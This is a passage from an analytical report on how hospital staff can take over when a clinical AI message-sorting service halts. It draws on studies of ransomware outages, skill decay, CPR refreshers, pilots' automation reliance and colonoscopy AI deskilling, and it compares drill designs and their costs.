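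Neprash and colleagues used two comparison groups: similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state and hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. Their appendix gives the estimates and standard errors behind this table.

| Patients and comparison | Change in deaths in hospital, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked hospitals, against similar hospitals | +1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
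| Attacked hospitals, against those attacked later | +1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
| First comparison, without the two largest attacks | +1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 |
| Second comparison, without the two largest attacks | +1.26 | 0.14 to 2.38 |
| Unattacked hospitals in the same region | +0.13 | −0.16 to 0.42 |
| Nearest unattacked hospitals | +0.03 | −0.87 to 0.93 |

About 3.7% of patients in the sample died in hospital, so a rise of 1.27 percentage points is an increase of about a third. That is one more death for every 79 patients who were in hospital when the attack began. The increase is given as 34% to 38% in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

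The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the earlier version it was only 0.77 points, and a difference that large would occur by chance 7% of the time. The researchers have since matched the comparison hospitals more closely to the attacked ones. Excluding the two largest attacks makes the result less certain, as expected with less data, but barely changes the estimates.

The earlier version found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, which is another reason for caution. If an attack delays discharges, some patients who would have died at home a few days later may die in hospital instead, which would raise hospital deaths without raising total deaths. But many deaths in the month after discharge are unrelated to the attack, and they make a real effect harder to detect.

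The pattern across attacks suggests that disruption kills some patients. In the earlier version, deaths in hospital rose by 1.28 to 1.87 points in the 31 attacks where the press reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, more than in attacks overall. They rose by about 2.2 points among Black patients. The researchers link this to other evidence that disadvantaged patients suffer most when hospitals are overstretched. SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate of 42 to 67 extra deaths among Medicare patients over the six years. The total is small partly because only about 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack.

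These deaths are a poor guide to what would happen if a hospital stopped an AI tool, because ransomware can disable scanners, drug pumps and patient monitors along with the records. In the first week of an attack, hospitals' revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, which suggests that many patients didn't get their scans. If the message AI stopped working, doctors could still order a scan and read the result. The comparison would be closer for an AI built into the scanner itself.

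### Patients who go elsewhere

Hospitals hit by cyberattacks cope partly by treating fewer people. According to one study's abstract, their patient numbers fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. TechTarget describes a later study in which recovery took up to eight weeks. That study left out one attack that caused no disruption, so it may slightly overstate the harm. It also didn't examine patients' health.

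McGlave and colleagues found that the whole fall in admissions came from unplanned ones, not from postponing work such as planned operations. The number of patients arriving by ambulance fell by 26%. Emergency visits across the surrounding region hardly changed, so neighbouring hospitals must have taken in nearly all the patients who would otherwise have gone to the affected ones. Staff at those neighbouring hospitals were therefore part of the human fallback.

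Neighbouring hospitals seem to have managed without a large rise in deaths. Among all unattacked hospitals in the region, the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.4 points. The results are much less conclusive for the nearest hospitals, which probably received the most patients and where an increase of up to 0.9 points remains possible.

*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023) examines a month-long attack on Scripps, a health-care organisation in San Diego. At two neighbouring emergency departments, time in the waiting room rose by a third and the wait for admitted patients by a quarter, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Scripps ransomware post-mortem reveals significant ripple effects for nearby hospitals*. The researchers compared the four weeks before the attack with the period after it, so they can't separate the effect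 of the attack from that of anything else that changed that month, such as a seasonal rise in visits. Still, more ambulances arrived at both departments, as one would expect if Scripps was turning them away.

Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire detected network problems on 8 November 2026 and began diverting ambulances the next day. On 10 November it still had no phones or internet and had cancelled outpatient laboratory and radiology appointments, according to McLaughlin's *Monadnock Community Hospital faces second day of phone and internet outages* (2026). The phones came back after about a week. According to McLaughlin's *Monadnock Community Hospital confirms cyber incident* (2026), the emergency department was then treating people who arrived on their own but not those in ambulances. The hospital went ahead with minor procedures but postponed some major operations.

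Monadnock Community Hospital had hoped to restore its services by 30 November. It missed that date, and in early December it had recovered only some smaller programs and could not give a new date, as McLaughlin reported in *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* (2026). The outage had by then lasted more than three weeks. It was also straining the nearby Cheshire Medical Center, according to NHPR's *As Monadnock hospital grapples with ambulance diversion, Cheshire Medical feels the strain* (2026). Cheshire asked ambulance crews to take noncritical patients to other hospitals when that was safe, as EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reports.

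Diverting patients depends on neighbouring hospitals having working computers. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals, so a hospital that lost its computers couldn't assume that its neighbours' computers still worked.

Diversion might be easier for an AI service than for a hospital, because messages travel instantly and software needs no beds. If the message service sent all 1,000 of its hourly messages to a neighbour whose AI was working normally, and that AI held 1% for human review, the neighbour would need only one more reviewer. The neighbour would also need enough computing capacity, permission to see the patients' records, and a different AI, since the same fault could otherwise stop both services.

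### How long staff can keep going

Researchers have measured delays much better than how well staff keep up their work as an outage goes on. None of these studies tracked the same staff from the first day of an outage to the last to see whether their work got worse. The Swedish study collected ratings five times a day but reported only one average for the whole downtime.

The laboratory interviews suggest that a long outage could wear staff down. Nurses had received no formal training for downtime and relied on senior colleagues who remembered working on paper. Those colleagues had to help the others while looking after their own patients. A hospital can manage this way for one night but not for four days, because the same few people can't stay on duty that long.

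Mistakes also build up as shifts change. Some staff knew only half the steps of a procedure and improvised something close to the rest. Their methods made sense to them, but the next shift had to work out what they had done. With eight-hour shifts, a four-day outage involves about a dozen handovers. The nurse in charge of a ward, who normally checks every patient's status on a screen, had to trust that each colleague was keeping up.

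Press accounts that McGlave and colleagues collected are more dramatic. Several weeks into a 2020 attack, a Vermont nurse said the only comparable experience was working in a burn unit after the Boston Marathon bombing. In 2022, emergency nurses in Washington state reportedly called 911 for help. Journalists look for such stories, however, and McGlave and colleagues note that many attacks caused little or no disruption.

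Some indirect evidence suggests that the extra work is considerable. McGlave and colleagues found that the number of clinicians treating patients didn't change during attacks. Because there were 17% to 24% fewer patients, there were about 20% to 32% more clinicians per patient. Deaths still rose, so either working without computers took more time than the drop in patients freed up, or the missing equipment mattered more than the staff.

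Hospitals' patient numbers recovered within a few weeks on average, which suggests that working on paper doesn't keep getting harder in most outages. But the average includes hospitals that quickly got their systems back, so it doesn't show that staff can work on paper indefinitely. Ambulances were still bypassing Monadnock in the fourth week.

### Getting the paper back into the computer

When the computers come back online, their records are out of date, and a doctor who relies on them could prescribe a drug that a colleague stopped on paper the night before.

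The Sydney district has an unusually detailed procedure for this stage, which it tested in May 2022 during a planned eight-hour outage that began at 10 p.m. on a Friday. During downtime, staff list every admission, transfer, discharge and change of medication on a standard form. When the system returns, pairs of one doctor and one pharmacist use the forms to decide which patients' records to correct first. Nurses keep giving each patient drugs from the paper chart until a pair has finished with that patient's record, so the hospital uses both paper and computer records for a while.

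The district allows two to three hours for a pair to correct the drug charts on a ward that uses a lot of medication, such as cardiology, and 30 to 45 minutes on other wards. In a hospital with ten wards of each kind, one pair would need 25 to 37.5 hours, or 50 to 75 hours of skilled labour. Five pairs working at once would need 5 to 7.5 hours, almost as long as the outage. Drug charts are only part of the work, and a longer outage would presumably produce more changes to enter.

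Staff don't copy everything from the paper records into the electronic ones. The district adds a note to each patient's electronic record saying that the system was unavailable and that details of that period are on paper. This is sensible for human readers, who can fetch the paper. An AI that relied on the electronic record would miss whatever was only on paper, so a hospital that restarted its AI too early could get bad advice about its sickest patients, whose treatment changes most often.

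The message service would have less to enter afterward because its records would stay online throughout a halt, so staff could mark each message as handled while they worked. A hospital can't do this during a records outage, but many AI services could if someone had built a simple tool for it in advance.

### What a study of a halted clinical AI would measure

None of these hospital studies covers a halt of an AI that does the work itself. Some known cases come only slightly closer. When the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, the pandemic was also changing much else, so comparing patients before and after would reveal little about the effect of the pause. The colonoscopy studies mentioned earlier measure how well doctors work unaided after using AI, but not what happens when a whole service loses its AI at once.

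For a fairer comparison, a hospital that already has to stop its AI for maintenance could choose the hours at random from a list of acceptable ones, then compare them with the hours it didn't choose. In Harrison and colleagues' study, long operations were more likely to coincide with an outage. Researchers could avoid that problem here by counting every case that arrived in a chosen hour, however long it took.

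The researchers would need to know how long it took from each case's arrival to a person's decision, including cases that nobody reached, and whether the decision was right. Clinicians could review a sample of cases later without knowing whether the AI had been on.

They would also have to count the effects on others. If 100 people stop their usual work to sort messages, their own patients wait, and if the service diverts cases to a neighbouring one, the delays there should be counted too. Staff workload should be measured separately because, as Motala's experience shows, a service can look normal from outside while its staff are struggling.

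Deaths would be the wrong main outcome for a small study, because detecting a rise as large as the one Neprash and colleagues found would take about 4,000 patients in each group. Detecting delays would take far fewer cases. Suppose the message service normally gets 95% of urgent messages to a nurse within half an hour, and a halt cuts this to 90%. If each message were independent, detecting the difference would take about 430 urgent messages with the AI on and 430 with it off. At 76 urgent messages an hour, less than six hours of halts would provide the 430 with the AI off.

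Messages in the same halt aren't independent, because one missing password can delay them all. Twelve half-hour halts would therefore be more informative than a single six-hour one. But short halts can't show how people perform in the ninth hour or on the third day, and a hospital could hardly justify switching off a useful AI for three days, so that evidence has to come from real failures. The staff who take over will be too busy to fill in forms, as staff in the American laboratory were, so the service would need software that records the time of every message and decision even when the AI is off.

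## Whether occasional drills keep people able to take over

Nurses got through the four-day laboratory outage with help from senior colleagues who remembered working on paper. Once those colleagues retire, the hospital will have to teach staff how to work that way. The usual method is a drill, in which staff work without the system even though managers could switch it back on.

People who stop doing a job can lose their skill and forget the fallback procedure, such as where the paper forms are and who is in charge. They can also lose track of the current situation, because the system has been monitoring it for them. A drill in March may still help staff remember the procedure in October, but it won't help them know which patients are waiting for an answer when the system stops.

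### How quickly unused skills fade

The best-known estimate of skill loss comes from a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Arthur and colleagues. Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023) reports its main results. People lost almost no skill within a day, but about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. However, just over half of the 189 results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% (about four) came from gaps of more than a year.

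Tatel drew on 457 sources, but only for skills that involve physical movement. The average change in accuracy, in standard deviations, was roughly

−0.25 − 0.08*m*,

where *m* is the number of months without regular use. After a year, the predicted loss is 1.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 89% of people who had just finished training.

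A later version of this analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, but half their gains in speed only after 13. If the same is true of sorting patient messages, staff might clear messages at close to their old pace during a halt while making many more mistakes. A manager who watched only the length of the queue could easily miss those mistakes.

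Sorting messages relies mostly on judgement, so the ability may fade at a different rate from a physical skill. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones. But Tatel found signs that people retain complex tasks better than simple ones, and real-world tasks better than laboratory ones.

People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the early twentieth century, one researcher learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how fast the skill came back after 25 years and again after 50. Tatel warns that many studies average several attempts after the gap, so they probably understate how badly people do on the first one. If the message service halted, the lost skill would mostly affect the patients who write in the first hour.

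### What short, frequent practice does for resuscitation

Like a fallback, cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is something most staff rarely do for real but must do well immediately, and the skill fades fast. Mokhtari Nori, Saghafinia and colleagues (2012), in *CPR Training for Nurses*, tested 112 nurses, whose average score rose from 10.7 to 17.8 out of 20 after a four-hour course. Ten weeks later it was 15.3, a drop of more than a third of the gain. Tatel cites another study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first-aid and life-support test two years after they qualified.

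Brief monthly practice seems to help a lot. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2018) reports a trial that randomly assigned 167 people to practise on a dummy every one, three, six or twelve months. Each session had up to three two-minute attempts with feedback. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly could perform excellent CPR, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% in the three-, six- and twelve-month groups. "Excellent" meant that at least 90% of compressions over two minutes had the right depth and rate and let the chest recoil fully.

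Even the monthly group spent little more than an hour a year on compressions. That was more total practice than the other groups got, so the trial can't show whether the spacing or the amount mattered more. In the monthly group, 42% still fell short of the standard.

Practice every three months may be little better than practice every six. The trial found only a small difference between those two groups, and *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found none. However, average scores in the 2025 study were already about 95%, which left little room for a difference.

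*Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 148 new nurses trained in CPR, half of whom got one refresher after three months. At six months, scores had fallen 1.2 points since training for nurses who had the refresher and 7.8 points for the others. The typical nurse in both groups was below the pass mark by then. The refresher's benefit wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, which followed both groups over time. The groups also worked at different hospital sites, which may have differed in other ways. The few nurses who had performed CPR on a real patient retained the skill better.

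A review of training in CPR for children, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, similarly found that sessions held at least monthly improved performance in simulations, while less frequent ones had mixed results. As little as two minutes a month might be enough. The review couldn't link this training to patient outcomes, and it warns that frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out.

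If sorting messages were like CPR, a yearly drill would do little to maintain the skill. But CPR follows the same few steps every time, and people can practise all of them in two minutes, which is too short for a nurse to sort even one message.

### Pilots who could still handle the aircraft

Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation, so they are a closer match for people who work alongside an AI. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, switching off different parts of the automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014).

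The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but mostly sound, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic guidance off. On the approach to the airport area, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes with the guidance off and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation equipment. Their more serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart. Four pilots, for example, never set the final course printed on it.

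Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

Seven pilots said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A drill at the message service that always began with the same announced fault could have the same weakness. Staff would learn how to respond once told of the fault, but not how to recognise a different one.

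Pilots whose minds wandered more during the sessions made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. They may have stopped following the flight when automation was on, and so lost the habit of working out where they were. The study can't establish this, because it had only 16 pilots and no comparison group that had always flown by hand. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practice the mental tasks more often and monitor the automation more closely, but they question how much people can improve at watching a system that seldom fails.

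### Doctors' unaided work after using AI

Direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

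The doctors' centres still performed nearly half of their 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period without AI. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. This would suggest that the doctors were looking less carefully, since they had little chance to forget how to work without AI.

However, AI may not have caused the lower detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain it. The patients may also have differed between the two periods the study compared.

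Two other details support this caution. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI. That is also below the original 28.4%, although AI usually raises detection in trials, so something else may have lowered both rates. Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates. One would expect this if some centres had simply had an unusually good three months beforehand. However, the team also said that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

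A Norwegian follow-up found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure related to but different from the one in the earlier study.

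| Doctors | Detection before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure | Adjusted change in odds, before to after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | −31% (−47% to −11%) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −7% (−24% to +12%) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | +3% (−21% to +34%) |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the intervals for experienced doctors overlap and a true fall of about two to five percentage points would fit both. The Norwegian study could also have missed a brief decline, which matters because the first day is the most important for someone who takes over during a halt. Its experienced doctors averaged 174 colonoscopies each after the AI was gone, so a weak first week or two would hardly change their overall result.

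The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but kept no clear benefit afterwards. A newcomer who performs well with AI may therefore be no better prepared to work without it.

### What hospital guidance recommends

The SAFER guide *Contingency Planning* recommends training and testing hospital staff for downtime because many may never have worked on paper. It also recommends that each care area keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours, that staff have a small reference card, and that hospitals hold an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year. Clinicians should also know how to log in to a read-only copy of the records, which may need a different password.

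An eight-hour supply of forms would have covered the London intensive care unit's outage but only a twelfth of the Swedish one. The guide also recommends testing machines much more often than people. Hospitals should ideally test the read-only copy every week and the backup generator every month, and those with round-the-clock care should test their backup computer site every quarter.

A yearly drill also misses most nurses. A full-time nurse works about five of the 21 eight-hour shifts in a week, so a drill that covers one shift involves about 24% of the nurses, and each nurse takes part about once every four years. A hospital that wanted everyone to practise yearly would need at least five drills a year, including some on nights and weekends.

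The guide labels staff training and testing "required", meaning that it is mandatory under a federal rule or as a condition of taking part in public insurance. But the yearly unannounced drill is only one of the suggestions for putting this into practice. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, also requires a contingency plan. According to the guide, such a plan will cover many, but not all, of its safety recommendations.

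### A quiet Sunday morning as practice

Planned maintenance lets a hospital practise with real patients with little extra disruption, since the system has to go down anyway. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports the night-time shutdown described earlier, which took place on a Sunday at Severance Hospital in Seoul. Staff had received user guides and taken part in training sessions and mock drills. They wrote 22 prescriptions during the shutdown, one for every 88 inpatients.

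The drill tested the backup software well but the staff poorly. The emergency prescription program was opened by 282 people, about 13 for every prescription, and most of them learned little beyond how to log in.

A failure at ten on a Tuesday morning would be very different, because the hospital has about 10,000 outpatient visits on a working day (2.6 million a year) and none on a Sunday. The technical team had also updated the program's patient list by hand just before the shutdown. After a sudden failure, staff would have to rely on the last automatic update, which might not include a patient who had just arrived.

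The program also spared staff the older fallback of writing prescriptions on paper and carrying them to the pharmacy. Of the 93 users who answered a survey afterwards, 67 said their department was always prepared for the paper fallback. But only 11 said they could always write or carry out a prescription by hand, while 74 would need guidelines and eight couldn't do it at all. Respondents evidently considered a department prepared if it had the forms and instructions. That may be enough for a prescription form, which a reference card can explain, but a card is much less help to someone who has to judge whether a patient's headache is dangerous.

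### Whether drills help in a real outage

The hospital outage studies described earlier did not compare places that drill often with places that rarely do, so they can't show how much drills help. The closest evidence comes from the Swedish outage, where all three emergency departments had just worked without their records system during the planned part of the shutdown. Norrköping's department still became badly overcrowded. Recent practice apparently didn't make up for its lack of a shared patient list, or for whatever else set that department apart.

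Drills are also of limited use if they only teach people to follow the existing procedure. In the American safety reports on downtime, 21 of the 76 events happened even though staff had successfully carried out the procedure. Drills could have prevented those events only if hospitals had used them to find and correct faults in the procedure.

Researchers could measure the value of drills fairly directly by randomly assigning 100 willing hospitals to drill either once a year or once a quarter. If unplanned outages were as common as in the 2014 government survey, about 59 of the hospitals would have one within a year. Researchers could then compare how quickly staff in each group switched to the fallback, how long test results took and how many patients staff misidentified. Most of the outages would probably be short, so they would learn little about how staff perform on the third day of a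 long one.

### Live drills, simulation and regular work without the AI

A live drill at the message service would expose some patients to a risk that the AI could have spared them. About 300 urgent messages would arrive during a four-hour drill. If the share that staff missed was five percentage points higher than the AI's, care would be delayed for about 15 more people.

The service could avoid most of this harm by letting the AI keep sorting in the background, with its answers hidden from staff. A supervisor would see any message the AI marked urgent but a person marked routine, and could step in at once. A hospital can't do this when it shuts down its records system. But the check catches mistakes only where the AI is right, and staff who know about it may take less care than they would in a real halt.

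In a simulation, staff would sort old messages whose outcomes the service already knows, which puts no patient at risk. Trainers could also include rare faults and emergencies. Another option is for staff to regularly sort some of the day's real messages without the AI. The table compares the yearly cost of these options for a fallback of 300 people, the number the service would need for the 72-hour test. It assumes that each message takes six minutes to sort and that 7.6% of real messages are urgent.

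| Practice | Staff hours a year | Messages sorted per participant | Urgent messages per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One four-hour live drill with 100 people | 400 | 40 | 3 |
| Half an hour of simulation a month, with half the messages urgent | 1,800 | 60 | 30 |
| One hour a month of real messages without the AI | 3,600 | 120 | 9 |
| One hour a week of real messages without the AI | 15,600 | 520 | 40 |

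Simulation is by far the cheapest way to give people experience with urgent messages. But if half the messages in a session are urgent, staff will be looking for danger. In a real halt they would have to find one urgent message among a dozen ordinary ones, and people seem to be much worse at spotting danger when it is rare. Trainers should run some sessions in which urgent messages are as rare as in a real halt.

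Regular work on real messages takes more staff time, about nine full-time jobs for the weekly version. It is the only option in the table that also keeps people aware of the current situation. If 300 people each worked one hour a week, spread evenly over day and night, about two of them would be sorting messages at any moment. When the AI stopped, those two would already know about that morning's outbreak or the previous day's change to the routing rules, and could brief the others as they logged in.

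The service could practise its procedure separately by calling 100 people on the roster once a month, at an unannounced hour, and counting how many log in and open a test message within 15 minutes. Each drill would take only 25 hours of labour in total and involve no patient messages. It could also reveal early on whether many of the phone numbers were out of date.
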